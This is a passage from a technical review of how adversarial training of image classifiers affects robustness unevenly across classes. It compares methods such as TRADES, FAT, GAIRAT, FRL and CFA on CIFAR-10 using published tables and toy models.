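| 0 | 3.1 | 90.2 | 85.8 | 30.7 | 26.2 |
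| 0.10 | 6.2 | 90.0 | 81.3 | 50.6 | 41.9 |
| 0.15 | 12.4 | 86.0 | 72.1 | 79.0 | 65.1 |
| 0.20 | unlimited | 85.0 | 70.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |

Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training at a radius of 0.15 lowers clean accuracy by 4 points for the easy class and 14 for the hard class. It raises robust accuracy by 48 points for the easy class and 39 for the hard class. At a radius of 0.20, the classifier does not use the non-robust features at all.

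TRADES shows a similar unequal trade-off on real images. When Wei and colleagues raised β from 1 to 8 on CIFAR-10, easy classes became more robust and lost little clean accuracy, while bird, cat and deer lost a lot of clean accuracy and gained little robustness. Xu, Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they raised β from 1 to 6. Average clean accuracy fell by 5.0 points and average robust accuracy rose by 8.4 points, while the worst class lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy and gained 7.1 points of robust accuracy.

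The model fits other evidence less well. Its formulas give the same gap between the two classes with and without the attack, apart from rounding in the table, but in the CIFAR-10 measurements the gap between automobile and cat was about 20 points wider under attack. The model also assumes that non-robust features serve both classes equally well, so a classifier using only those features would have no gap. Benz and colleagues built one training set with mainly robust features and another with mainly non-robust ones, and trained a ResNet-18 on each. Both networks had unequal class accuracies. The researchers conclude that feature robustness has little to do with the disparity. A milder conclusion is that cats may lack dependable features of either kind.

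Theorem 4 also guarantees that the hard class gains some robustness as w grows. Experiments on real images with larger training radii contradict this.

### A larger radius and a shifted boundary

Xu, Liu and colleagues describe a different mechanism, in which the attack moves the decision boundary towards the hard class. Their theory has two classes with bell-shaped distributions centred at equal distances on either side of zero, with the hard class more spread out. An attack of radius ε can move every point towards the other class by ε, so training against it amounts to ordinary training with each class's centre moved ε towards the other.

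Suppose that, in one dimension, the easy class is centred at −2 with a standard deviation of 1 and the hard class is centred at +2 with a standard deviation of 2. The boundary that makes the fewest errors is at −0.34 for unaltered points and at +0.24 under an attack of radius 1. The table gives the accuracy of each boundary, in per cent, under both conditions.

| Training | Clean, easy | Clean, hard | Attacked, easy | Attacked, hard |
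|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, boundary at −0.34 | 95.2 | 87.9 | 74.5 | 74.9 |
| Adversarial, boundary at +0.24 | 98.7 | 81.1 | 89.2 | 64.8 |

Adversarial training raises average robust accuracy from 74.7% to 77.0% because the easy class gains nearly 15 percentage points while the hard class loses 10. With the class centres closer together, more examples lie in the region where the classes overlap. The easy class is tightly packed, so a small shift of the boundary protects many of its examples and exposes fewer from the hard class.

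In this example, a hard class can lose robustness, which cannot happen in the model of Wei and colleagues. But the easy class also gains clean accuracy, whereas the easy classes automobile and ship both lost some on CIFAR-10. So a boundary shift can be only part of what happens in a real network.

In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, Ma, Wang and Liu (2022) extend the theory by proving that, in a similar two-class model, the variance of robust accuracy across classes increases with the training radius, provided that the class with the larger variance is the one they treat as vulnerable. They also tested the effect of the radius by training three networks on CIFAR-10 with standard AT at radii of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. The table shows robust accuracy for ResNet-50 under FGSM at 16/255. The spread in the last column is the standard deviation across all ten classes,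 in percentage points, calculated from the paper's variances.

| Training radius | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0 | 17.5 | 39.9 | 34.2 | 28.9 | 11.1 |
| 8/255 | 10.9 | 16.7 | 49.6 | 53.5 | 37.7 | 15.4 |
| 12/255 | 8.9 | 13.7 | 50.4 | 60.4 | 39.4 | 17.7 |
| 16/255 | 7.8 | 13.7 | 51.4 | 62.4 | 41.3 | 19.7 |

The average rose by 12.4 points, while cat and deer each lost about 4. Ma and colleagues conclude that adversarial training sacrifices vulnerable classes to improve the average. The drop for cat is only 42 test images, and robust accuracy on the worst class can change by more than that from one epoch to the next. Ma and colleagues also don't report the spread between runs. However, cat declined at every increase in the radius and deer never recovered, so chance is a less likely explanation.

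Their other results are harder to interpret because the test attacks were so strong. Under PGD-20 at 16/255, ResNet-18 trained at 4/255 had an average robust accuracy of 3.5%, which leaves the classes little room to differ. As the training radius rose to 16/255, the average reached 22.5% and the spread grew from 3.2 to 11.3 points. Divided by the average, however, the spread fell from 0.89 to 0.50. A growing spread may therefore mean just that the network has gained some robustness, more for some classes than for others. The falling figures for cat and deer are better evidence of harm, although they come from FGSM, a weak attack.

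### Eight radii at two stages of training

To test the effect of the training radius, Wei and colleagues trained eight networks on CIFAR-10 at radii from 2/255 to 16/255 and attacked all of them with PGD-10 at the usual test strength of 8/255. For each class, they averaged robust accuracy over epochs 101 to 120, when overall robustness is highest, and again over epochs 181 to 200, at the end of training. Averaging removes most of the fluctuation between epochs.

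Around the best checkpoint, the easy classes became steadily more robust as the training radius rose from 2/255 to 16/255. The hard classes improved only up to 8/255, and beyond that their robust accuracy fell, most clearly for bird, cat and deer. This split is not visible in the best overall robust accuracy, which was about the same for the networks trained above 8/255 as for the one trained at 8/255.

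At the end of training, however, every class was more robust when the training radius was larger, including hard classes such as bird, cat and deer. Whether a larger radius harms or helps a hard class therefore depends on when one measures robustness.

Robust overfitting explains how both results can be true. A class's final robust accuracy is its peak robust accuracy minus any later drop. A larger radius can lower the peak but also reduce the later drop, probably because stronger attacks make the training images harder to memorize. In an invented example, the cat class peaks at 26% and ends at 17% with a radius of 8/255, but peaks at 24% and ends at 20% with a radius of 12/255. The larger radius lowers the peak by two points but shrinks the later drop from nine points to four, so the class ends three points higher.

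Hard classes have much to gain from less overfitting. In five runs of standard AT, Wei and colleagues recorded an average accuracy under AutoAttack of 46.7% at the best checkpoint and 43.0% at the last. The worst class fell from 20.1% to 15.5%. Overfitting thus cost the average about a twelfth of its robustness and the worst class nearly a quarter. (For this comparison, they chose the best checkpoint by the sum of average and worst-class robust accuracy.)

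Early stopping avoids most of this loss without a larger radius, so the results near the peak matter more in practice. They agree with Ma and colleagues' results for hard classes at large radii. In that paper's table, the cat class lost 1.1 points between training radii of 4/255 and 8/255 and another 3.1 points between 8/255 and 16/255, even though the training radius never exceeded the test radius. Both experiments raised the radius for every class at once. Raising it only for a hard class could have a different effect, because neighbouring classes would keep their smaller radius and have less opposing influence on the decision boundary.

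### Classes that look alike

In the theories of Ma and colleagues, Wei and colleagues, and Xu, Liu and colleagues, difficulty is a property of the class itself. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue that it depends more on which other classes the network has to tell that class apart from. Their method, distance-aware fair adversarial training (DAFA), takes the similarity between classes into account.

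In their simplest experiment, they trained one robust classifier on cat and four other animal classes from CIFAR-10, and another on cat and four non-animal classes. Both used the same cat images and the same number of classes. Cat had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first classifier and the highest in the second. So the difficulty of cat in CIFAR-10 depends partly on the other classes, not only on the cat images.

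Lee and colleagues also trained classifiers to separate bird from one other class at a time. The other classes were deer, horse and truck, in order of increasing distance from bird as measured in a network trained with TRADES. Accuracy on bird rose with distance in both ordinary and adversarial training, and the accuracy gap between the two classes shrank.

The one-dimensional example above explains this result. An attack of radius 1 moves each centre one unit closer to zero, which removes half the distance between the centres when they are at −2 and +2 but only a quarter when they are at −4 and +4. With the wider spacing and the same standard deviations, adversarial training gives 98.7% robust accuracy on the easy class and 97.0% on the hard one, a gap of under 2 points instead of about 24. Theorems 1 and 2 of Lee and colleagues prove more generally that both the hard class's error and the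 gap shrink as the classes move apart. A fixed radius therefore harms classes more when they are close together, which helps explain why adversarial training widens an existing gap.

This account fits the errors that networks make. Lee and colleagues found that a robust network misclassifies cats far more often as similar classes, such as dog, than as dissimilar ones. Benz and colleagues saw the same pattern in CIFAR-100, which groups its classes into 20 families. The network often confused classes within the "people" family but almost never misclassified a person as a reptile.

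Lee and colleagues report that, across all ten CIFAR-10 classes, robust accuracy rises with a class's average distance from the others and shows no apparent relation to its variance. This weakens the theories in which the hard class is the more spread-out one. But the correlation with distance is partly circular, because the distances come from a trained network, and a network that can't distinguish cats from dogs will place them close together. The experiment that put the same cats among different classes avoids this problem, so it is the stronger evidence.

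Similarity alone doesn't explain why cat fares worse than dog. In the confusion matrix of Benz and colleagues, mistakes between two similar classes were about equally common in each direction, but in the first table cat had only half the robust accuracy of dog. Cat may resemble more of the other classes. Another possibility is that similarity determines how many images the model confuses between two classes, while differences in spread or in the reliability of features determine which class is misclassified more often. The theory in *DAFA* combines similarity and spread, since it makes one class harder by giving it a larger variance and then varies the distance between the classes. None of these experiments separates the effect of similarity from these other differences within a single pair such as cat and dog.

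### The gap in later measurements

The gap has persisted in later tests with stronger attacks. Lee and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with TRADES on three data sets, including STL-10, another collection of photographs in ten classes. They tested it with adaptive auto attack, a strong automatic attack similar in purpose to AutoAttack. The figures below are averages over the last five epochs of three runs.

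| Data set | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Attacked, average | Attacked, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 49.8 | 21.3 |
| STL-10 | 61.1 | 39.3 | 31.4 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.3 | 16.8 | 25.6 | 1.3 |

On CIFAR-100, the worst class has almost no robustness, but each class has only 100 test images, and the lowest of 100 class scores will be low partly by chance. On STL-10, which has ten classes like CIFAR-10, the worst class still has only a quarter of the average robust accuracy.

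Cat and deer were still the most vulnerable classes in 2025, when *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* compared several training methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 under a 100-step PGD attack. The paper's own method, which aims to even out robustness across classes, raised their robust accuracy substantially compared with standard AT and TRADES, but some of the stronger classes became slightly less robust. These results show that the gap between classes remains when researchers apply the older training methods to a small network, but not how large it is in the strongest recent models, which use larger networks and far more training data. *GF-Score* (2026) provides a method for evaluating robustness class by class.

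## Friendly Adversarial Training measured class by class

FAT appears to be the only method with a separate attack strength for each image that researchers have tested class by class under AutoAttack. Wei and colleagues ran the test in 2023, using FAT as a baseline for their own method, which sets the strength by class. They trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 five times with each of standard AT, TRADES and FAT, then attacked the models at 8/255. On average, FAT protected the classes about as well as standard AT, but it protected the worst class less.

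### Higher clean accuracy, lower robust accuracy

The table gives mean percentages at the best checkpoint, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

| Training | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | AutoAttack, average | AutoAttack, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 82.3 ± 0.8 | 63.9 ± 1.6 | 46.7 ± 0.5 | 20.1 ± 1.3 |
| TRADES | 82.3 ± 0.1 | 67.8 ± 0.6 | 48.3 ± 0.3 | 21.7 ± 0.5 |
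| FAT | 84.6 ± 0.4 | 69.2 ± 0.8 | 45.7 ± 0.6 | 17.2 ± 1.3 |

On average, FAT had 2.3 points more clean accuracy than standard AT and 1.0 point less robust accuracy. On the worst class, both differences were more than twice as large, with 5.3 points more clean accuracy and 2.9 points less robust accuracy. In relative terms, FAT lost 2% of standard AT's average robust accuracy and 14% of its worst-class robust accuracy.

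FAT is fairer than standard AT only on clean examples. It shrinks the gap between average and worst-class accuracy from 18.4 to 15.4 points on those examples, but widens it from 26.6 to 28.5 points under attack.

On CIFAR-10, the worst class is usually cat. Assuming it was cat both with and without the attack, the share of cats that the model classifies correctly but AutoAttack can flip was about 44% after standard AT and 52% after FAT. Across all images, the share rose only from about 36% to 39%. The model thus recognised more cats after FAT, but a larger share of them were vulnerable to attack.

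FAT scores 4.5 points lower than TRADES on the worst class, but TRADES also uses a different loss. Standard adversarial training is the better baseline because plain FAT differs from it only in when the attack stops.

### How firm the difference is

The worst-class scores of both methods had a standard deviation of 1.3 points between runs. If the true difference were 2.9 points, comparing one run of each method would give the wrong sign about 6% of the time. Averaging five runs of each reduces the standard error of the difference to about 0.8 points, so the measured difference is about 3.5 standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance in training.

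These deviations do not include variation from the choice of test images. The worst class has 1,000 of them, so 2.9 points is 29 images. A new set of 1,000 could change each method's score by about a point, though much of that change would be the same for both methods.

The choice of checkpoint is a bigger concern. In the single run of standard AT described earlier, the worst class jumped 4.6 points between epochs 108 and 110, which is more than the difference between FAT and standard AT.

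For their comparison, Wei and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest sum of overall and worst-class robust accuracy. The sum is 76.7 at epoch 108 and 80.7 at epoch 110, so epoch 110 ranks higher under their rule, while epoch 108 ranks higher under the usual one. Their rule gives an image of the worst class eleven times the weight of any other image, because it counts once in the average and ten times in its own class's score. In one comparison, *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) chooses the checkpoint by worst-class accuracy alone, measured on held-out images.

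Any selection rule that favors a high worst-class score will sometimes pick an epoch that scored well by chance, so the best-checkpoint figures are probably a little high for every method. Figures from the last checkpoint avoid this bias but reflect robust overfitting.

Weight averaging provides another check. From epoch 50, Wei and colleagues kept a running average of the network's parameters, weighting the previous average at 85% and the current parameters at 15%. If the average is updated once per epoch, about 80% of it comes from the last ten epochs, which smooths out much of the fluctuation. The table compares worst-class robust accuracy under AutoAttack with and without averaging. The last column is calculated from the published standard deviations.

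| Checkpoint | Standard AT | TRADES | FAT | FAT minus standard AT | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 20.1 | 21.7 | 17.2 | −2.9 | 0.8 |
| Best, averaged weights | 21.3 | 24.2 | 18.3 | −3.0 | 0.4 |
| Last | 15.5 | 18.5 | 14.8 | −0.7 | 1.1 |
| Last, averaged weights | 18.1 | 20.7 | 15.7 | −2.4 | 0.4 |

With averaged weights, FAT's deficit at the best checkpoint is almost unchanged and the runs agree more closely. At the last checkpoint, the difference is 0.7 points without averaging, which is within the noise, but the deficit is 2.4 points with averaging, so these results don't show that it disappears by the end of training. In all four rows, FAT's average robust accuracy is about one point lower than standard AT's, and its worst-class clean accuracy is 3.5 to 5.7 points higher.

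Wei and colleagues also added their class-wise method to standard AT and FAT. Worst-class robust accuracy improved for both, but it was still lower with FAT (20.9%) than with standard AT (24.4%).

Results on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, are less clear. There are only 50 test images per class, so Wei and colleagues reported the average score of the worst fifth of the classes instead of the single worst. At a radius of 4/255, this average was 2.6% for FAT and 3.6% for standard AT at the best checkpoint. With averaged weights, the scores were 4.1% and 4.2%. At the last checkpoint, FAT was 0.1 points ahead without weight averaging and 1.3 points behind with it. The scores are all close to zero and have no published spread, so they add little to the CIFAR-10 result.

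### Why FAT might weaken a hard class

Wei and colleagues do not explain FAT's low worst-class score, but they seem to have suspected a cause. When they combined FAT with their own class-wise radii, they raised the base radius "to avoid the attack being too weak to hard classes". FAT's stopping rule could weaken the attacks in this way. If the model misclassifies images of a hard class sooner, FAT stops attacking them sooner, and the model trains on weaker attacks for that class. This is an inference, since nobody seems to have published how many attack steps FAT uses for each class.

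Suppose the radius is 8/255, the step size is 2/255 and the attack has at most ten steps. A typical cat image is first misclassified at step 2 and a typical car image at step 9, and both stay misclassified after that. The table shows how many steps each attack takes and the most it can change any colour value.

| Training | Cat: steps | Cat: largest change | Car: steps | Car: largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
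| FAT, τ = 0 | 2 | 4/255 | 9 | 8/255 |
| FAT, τ = 1 | 3 | 6/255 | 10 | 8/255 |
| FAT, τ = 2 | 4 | 8/255 | 10 | 8/255 |
| Standard AT | 10 | 8/255 | 10 | 8/255 |

With τ = 0, the model trains on cats altered by at most 4/255 and on cars altered by up to 8/255. The car's attack also stops early, but only by one step, and by then it has had enough steps to reach the edge of the cube. With τ = 2, the cat's attack can reach the edge too, but it still has six fewer steps in which to raise the loss.

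A class also contains images that the model gets wrong from the start and images that no attack step flips. Xu, Liu and colleagues measured both on a network trained with standard AT. The network misclassified about 35 of every 100 cats before the attack, PGD flipped another 48, and 17 stayed correct. For cars, the numbers were 6, 28 and 66. If every flipped cat flips at step 2 and every flipped car at step 9, FAT with τ = 0 would take an average of 2.7 steps on a cat and 9.1 on a car. The largest possible change would average 3.3/255 for cats and 7.5/255 for cars. These proportions come from test images, and the contrast would be smaller on training images, which the network handles better.

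The first part of the explanation, that hard classes flip sooner, has some support. In *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022) attacked a ResNet-18 with up to 1,000 small steps per image and counted how many it took to cause an error. Classes that took more steps on average also had higher robust accuracy. Part of that correlation is probably automatic. If an image that never flips counts as 1,000 steps, a class with many robust images gets a high average regardless of how many steps its other images take.

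Better evidence comes from networks without adversarial training. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* reports that robust accuracy already differs between CIFAR-10 classes in such a network at several attack sizes. In *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023) cite earlier work that found cats and dogs closer to the decision boundary than airplanes. They also warn that the number of attack steps is an unreliable measure of vulnerability because it depends on the path the attack takes.

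In *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness*, Lin, Ji and colleagues (2023) report that 53.6% of CIFAR-10 training images withstood the first three steps of an attack, and that about three-quarters of those withstood all of it. About 46% of the images therefore flipped within three steps, and about 13% flipped later. With a step size of 2/255, PGD needs four steps to reach the edge of the cube, so most of the images that flip do so early enough for FAT with τ = 0 to train on a smaller change than standard AT would.

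The clean accuracy results also fit. Training on weaker attacks usually raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy, and with FAT both effects were larger on the worst class than on average. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021), which introduced MAIL, similarly argues that FAT preserves clean accuracy by keeping the model from learning from highly vulnerable data.

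### The conflict with results on larger radii

Experiments with the training radius seem to suggest the opposite, that weakening the attack on hard classes should help them. Larger radii widened the gap between classes, and robust accuracy on cat, bird and deer fell once the radius passed a certain point.

One possible explanation is that FAT weakens attacks in a range where hard classes still gain from stronger ones. Near the best checkpoint, Wei and colleagues saw hard classes decline only at training radii above 8/255, and FAT at 8/255 never uses a larger radius. The results of Ma and colleagues fit this explanation less well, because their cat class lost about a point between 4/255 and 8/255, though they tested it with a much larger attack.

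The other answer is that those experiments changed the radius for every class at once, while FAT mostly weakens the attack on vulnerable images. The earlier one-dimensional example illustrates the difference. It has a tightly packed easy class, a more spread-out hard class and a test attack of radius 1. The table gives the boundary with the fewest training errors and the resulting accuracies in per cent.

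| Radius for easy class | Radius for hard class | Boundary | Attacked, easy | Attacked, hard | Clean, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 89.2 | 64.8 | 81.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.08 | 82.1 | 70.6 | 85.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 90.6 | 63.4 | 80.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.42 | 92.2 | 61.4 | 78.5 |

Halving the radius for both classes raises the hard class's robust accuracy by 5.8 points, in line with the experiments on larger radii. Halving it for the hard class alone lowers that accuracy by 1.4 points. Training still perturbs the easy class's examples towards the boundary at the full radius, but perturbs the hard class's examples at only half, so the boundary moves further into the hard class. Whether a weaker attack helps or harms a hard class can therefore depend on whether the other classes get it too.

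In the example, however, the hard class also loses clean accuracy when only its own attack weakens, whereas FAT raised worst-class clean accuracy by 5.3 points. This may be partly because FAT weakens the attack unevenly within a class. With τ = 0, it leaves misclassified cats unaltered, which may help the model learn to recognise them, and attacks the most robust cats at full strength. FAT probably also weakens the attacks on cat's closest neighbours, such as dog, because they are fairly hard too.

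Wei and colleagues gave each class its own radius in FAT, smaller for hard classes than for easy ones, and worst-class robust accuracy rose from 17.2% to 18.9%. They set each radius by multiplying 8/255 by the sum of 0.7 and the class's robust accuracy in training. Any class with robust accuracy above 30% therefore got a radius larger than 8/255, and a hard class may have been among them late in training. The result shows that unequal radii can help FAT, but not that the gain came from even weaker attacks on the hard classes.

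A more direct test would record the number of steps and the size of the change for each class during FAT training. Another would apply FAT's stopping rule to every class except cat and see whether cat recovers. Until someone runs such a test, early stopping on hard classes remains a plausible but unproven cause of the deficit.

### A second test of FAT, and the results for GAIRAT

Sun and colleagues also compared FAT and GAIRAT with other methods on CIFAR-10. The table shows their reported error rates under PGD-20 at 8/255, converted to percentage accuracy.

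| Training | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | PGD-20, average | PGD-20, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 86.6 | 68.6 | 47.1 | 18.8 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 87.2 | 72.2 | 48.3 | 20.3 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.2 | 63.7 | 52.6 | 26.2 |
| FAT | 87.5 | 72.2 | 48.5 | 16.8 |
| GAIRAT | 83.3 | 65.1 | 50.8 | 20.7 |

FAT again has higher worst-class clean accuracy than standard AT, but its worst-class robust accuracy is lower, this time by 2.0 points. Its average robust accuracy is 1.4 points higher, so lower overall robustness cannot explain its lower worst-class score.

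The comparison with TRADES at β = 1 is even more telling, because the two methods nearly match on average clean accuracy, worst-class clean accuracy and average robust accuracy, yet FAT's worst-class robust accuracy is 3.5 points lower. If FAT only exchanged robustness for clean accuracy, as lowering β does, the two methods should have about the same worst-class robust accuracy. But these are single figures without a spread, and worst-class accuracy can change by more than 3.5 points between neighbouring epochs. They support the result of Wei and colleagues but would not establish it on their own.

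GAIRAT is 1.9 points ahead of standard AT on the worst class under PGD-20, as one might hope from a method that gives vulnerable images more weight. But PGD-20 is a poor test of GAIRAT, because GAIRAT's overall lead over standard AT reversed under AutoAttack and under the logit-scaling attack of Hitaj and colleagues. Its lead on the worst class could easily disappear under a stronger attack too. No one seems to have published GAIRAT's AutoAttack results by class.

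### Other per-example methods

Sun and colleagues' own method, Balance Adversarial Training (BAT), also stops PGD once an image is misclassified, so it provides another test of early stopping. It trains on both the last correctly classified version of the image and the first misclassified one. Without its second component, which deals with the wrong classes that attacks favour, BAT reached 71.2% clean accuracy and 26.1% robust accuracy under PGD-20 on the worst class, compared with 63.7% and 26.2% for TRADES at β = 6. This result counts against the idea that stopping early always harms a hard class, but the training losses also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of stopping.

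Lin and colleagues tested two methods that weight examples, MART and their own Hard Adversarial example Mining (HAM). Under PGD-20, robust accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class was 14.5% with standard AT, 24.5% with MART and 35.8% with HAM. HAM drops every image that withstands the first three attack steps and weights the others by how sharply the attack changes the model's scores. Dropping 10% to 40% of images at random instead left the worst class between 15.2% and 16.5%, so the choice of images mattered. The "FAT" in their tables is fairly adversarial training, a method by Ma and colleagues, not friendly adversarial training.

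If these gains are real, per-example methods can help the worst class. Lin and colleagues combined MART with HAM and reported 49.0% on the worst class, which is higher than the average robust accuracy of standard AT in most of the tests above. But all of their class results come from PGD-20, and HAM might share GAIRAT's weakness against stronger attacks because it is like an extreme form of GAIRAT, giving safe images no weight instead of very little. AutoAttack results for each class would show whether the gains are real.

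The only class-level evidence for MMA comes from *GF-Score*, which scores 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench without attacking them. An image's score is zero if the model misclassifies it. Otherwise, it is about 1.25 times the difference between the model's confidence in the correct class and its highest confidence in a wrong class. If the two confidences are 0.50 and 0.45, the score is about 0.06. The score is meant as a guaranteed lower limit on the Euclidean length of a successful attack, and *GF-Score* averages it over each class.

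The table shows the MMA model, two models trained with standard AT, and one trained with adversarial weight perturbation. This last method also perturbs the network's parameters during training, but it uses one radius for all images. The first column of numbers is robust accuracy on RobustBench in per cent, and the others are scores.

| Model | Robust accuracy | Average score | Lowest class score | Highest minus lowest |
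|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 66.1 | 0.086 | 0.039 (cat) | 0.127 |
| Standard AT, 2020 | 67.7 | 0.117 | 0.031 (cat, dog) | 0.200 |
| Standard AT, 2019 | 69.2 | 0.126 | 0.024 (dog) | 0.234 |
| Weight perturbation | 73.7 | 0.105 | 0.047 (dog) | 0.111 |

MMA has a lower average than either standard AT model, but a higher worst-class score and a narrower range. The scores are too uncertain to show that MMA protects classes more evenly. According to *GF-Score*, with 1,000 images per class, the class scores can be off by up to 0.069 at 95% confidence, which is larger than every worst-class score in the table. The actual errors are probably much smaller than this cautious limit, but the gap between 0.039 and 0.031 is also small.

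The scores also depend on how confident a model is, which can change without affecting any prediction. *GF-Score* offers a recalibrated version that divides the model's outputs by 2.7 before computing confidence. This raises MMA's average to 0.235, above the 0.212 of the 2020 standard AT model, which had scored higher before recalibration. The class-by-class table uses the uncalibrated scores. The models also differ in more than their training method, and the weight-perturbation model has more even scores across classes than MMA without using a separate attack strength for each example. These results don't show how MMA's worst class would fare under AutoAttack.

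There appear to be no published class-level results for IAAT or CAT, even in later papers on robust fairness. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024), for example, reports worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack but compares its method only with standard AT, TRADES and two methods designed for fairness.

### The claim about all per-example methods

Wei and colleagues conclude from FAT's score of 17.2% that per-example approaches are "not helpful for robustness fairness". They cite eight such approaches, including MMA, IAAT, CAT, MART and GAIRAT, but tested only FAT. They also compare FAT's score with that of TRADES, although the gap between FAT and standard AT is better evidence about early stopping.

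These methods treat vulnerable images so differently that findings about one may not apply to the others. IAAT and CAT store a small radius for each such image, so they might leave a hard class less protected, much as FAT does. The effect might last longer in IAAT because its radii change slowly. MMA also uses weak attacks on images near the boundary, but it attacks robust images beyond 8/255, which could widen the gap in attack strength between cats and cars. GAIRAT and MART keep the attack at full strength and give vulnerable images more weight. If FAT harms the worst class because its training attacks are weak, GAIRAT and MART should not have that problem, though they may have others.

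Wei and colleagues also argue more generally that a class-wise setting should fluctuate less than one chosen for each image, because it draws on many images. That is reasonable, but their results do not show that FAT is less stable than standard AT. The worst-class scores of both methods had the same standard deviation at the best checkpoint, and FAT's was smaller with averaged weights.

The evidence covers only FAT on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network. In that setting, FAT leaves the worst class two to three points less robust than standard AT does, but classifies more of that class's unaltered images correctly. Where the original MMA and GAIRAT models are available, researchers could test whether the same is true of them without new training, by running AutoAttack and counting the images in each class that are still classified correctly.

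## Setting attack strength by class instead of by example

A class-wise method uses the same training settings for every image in a class and adjusts them according to the class's overall performance. On CIFAR-10, several such methods raise worst-class robust accuracy from about 21% to between 25% and 31% under strong attacks, whereas FAT lowers it. The papers on the two best-known methods both report gains, even though Fair Robust Learning (FRL) increases the attack radius for hard classes and Class-wise calibrated Fair Adversarial training (CFA) reduces it. Experiments that change one setting at a time suggest that the radius matters less than other parts of these methods.

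### FRL: stronger attacks on hard classes

Xu, Liu and colleagues proposed FRL in the same paper that measured the gap between classes. It fine-tunes a network that has already been through adversarial training. Like TRADES, it divides a class's errors under attack into clean errors and boundary errors, which are images that the model classifies correctly until an attack flips them. Each of a class's two error rates may exceed the average over all classes by no more than a tolerance τ, which is 5 or 7 percentage points. FRL measures the rates on 300 held-out images per class and then updates a loss weight φ for each kind of error:

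$$\varphi_i \leftarrow \varphi_i + \alpha\,(R_i - R - \tau)$$

Here Rᵢ is the error rate of class i, R is the average error rate, and α is 0.05. If a class has a boundary error of 56%, the average is 41% and τ is 5 percentage points, the weight rises by 0.005 in one round.

Weights alone did not equalise the boundary errors. When Xu, Liu and colleagues gave the boundary error of the deer class up to 4.5 times its normal weight, that error fell but the clean error rose. Enlarging the training radius for deer by up to 2.5 times lowered the boundary error without raising the clean error. FRL therefore has a second rule, which adjusts the radius of each class up to a limit of 16/255:

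$$\epsilon_i \leftarrow \epsilon_i \exp\big(\alpha\,(R_i^{\text{boundary}} - \tau)\big)$$

The rule as printed does not compare each class with the average, though it presumably should, as the rule for the weights does. With α at 0.05 and τ at 5 points, a class whose boundary error stayed at 41%, the average for standard AT, would reach the limit in 39 rounds. Most classes would end up at or near 16/255.

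The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with τ at 5 points, converted from the paper's error rates.

| Training | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | PGD, average | PGD, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 84.5 | 66.2 | 43.6 | 17.3 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 80.4 | 60.9 | 50.7 | 22.4 |
| FRL with boundary weights | 84.0 | 77.5 | 42.4 | 26.7 |
| FRL with class radii | 83.1 | 75.1 | 48.1 | 24.5 |
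| FRL with both | 83.0 | 73.2 | 47.3 | 30.5 |

The full method's worst-class accuracy under PGD is 13 points higher than standard AT's, and its average clean accuracy is 1.5 points lower. But these rows do not isolate the effect of the radius, because all three versions of FRL appear to keep the extra weight on clean errors and have much higher worst-class clean accuracy than standard AT. On SVHN, the full method raised worst-class accuracy under PGD from 26.3% to 36.0% and slightly improved average clean and robust accuracy.

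Later tests on CIFAR-10 found smaller gains. When Sun and colleagues ran FRL, its worst class scored 19.4% or 23.8% under PGD-20, depending on τ, while TRADES reached 26.2%. Wei and colleagues used AutoAttack and measured 45.9% on average and 25.4% on the worst class for FRL. Compared with TRADES, whose loss it uses, FRL was 3.7 points better on the worst class and 2.4 points worse on average, with 0.5 points more clean accuracy. When both methods averaged their parameters over epochs, FRL's lead on the worst class shrank to 1.4 points and its deficit on average grew to 3.6.

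### CFA: weaker attacks on hard classes

Wei and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from their experiment with eight training radii, in which hard classes lost robustness near the best checkpoint once the radius passed 8/255. After each epoch, CFA sets a new radius for class k:

$$\epsilon_k = (\lambda + t_k)\,\epsilon$$

Here t is the share of the class's training images that the model classified correctly under attack in the previous epoch, and λ is a constant, set to 0.5 for standard AT. With ε at 8/255, a class with t = 0.3 gets a radius of 6.4/255 and one with t = 0.7 gets 9.6/255. In a run with these settings, bird, cat, deer and dog had radii below 8/255, while the easy classes had larger ones.

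The rule corrects itself, because when the radius for a class shrinks, more of its images withstand the attack, which raises t and enlarges the radius again. Suppose the share of a hard class's images that withstand a radius r, in units of 1/255, is 0.7 − 0.05r. At a radius of 8 the share is 0.3, so the next radius is 6.4. The share then rises to 0.38 and the radius to 7.0, and after a few more epochs the radius settles near 6.9. The constant λ also sets a minimum, so even a class with no robust images would get a radius of 4/255.

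With TRADES, λ is 0.3, and CFA also gives each class its own β:

$$\beta_k = (\lambda_2 + t_k)\,\beta$$

(The printed algorithm multiplies by ε here, which must be a misprint.) With β = 6 and λ₂ = 0.5, a hard class with t = 0.3 gets a β of 4.8, and an easy class with t = 0.7 gets 7.2. CFA then divides each image's loss by 1 + β, so that classes with a large β do not dominate training. This gives the loss on unaltered images a weight of 0.17 for the hard class and 0.12 for the easy one, a difference of about 40%.

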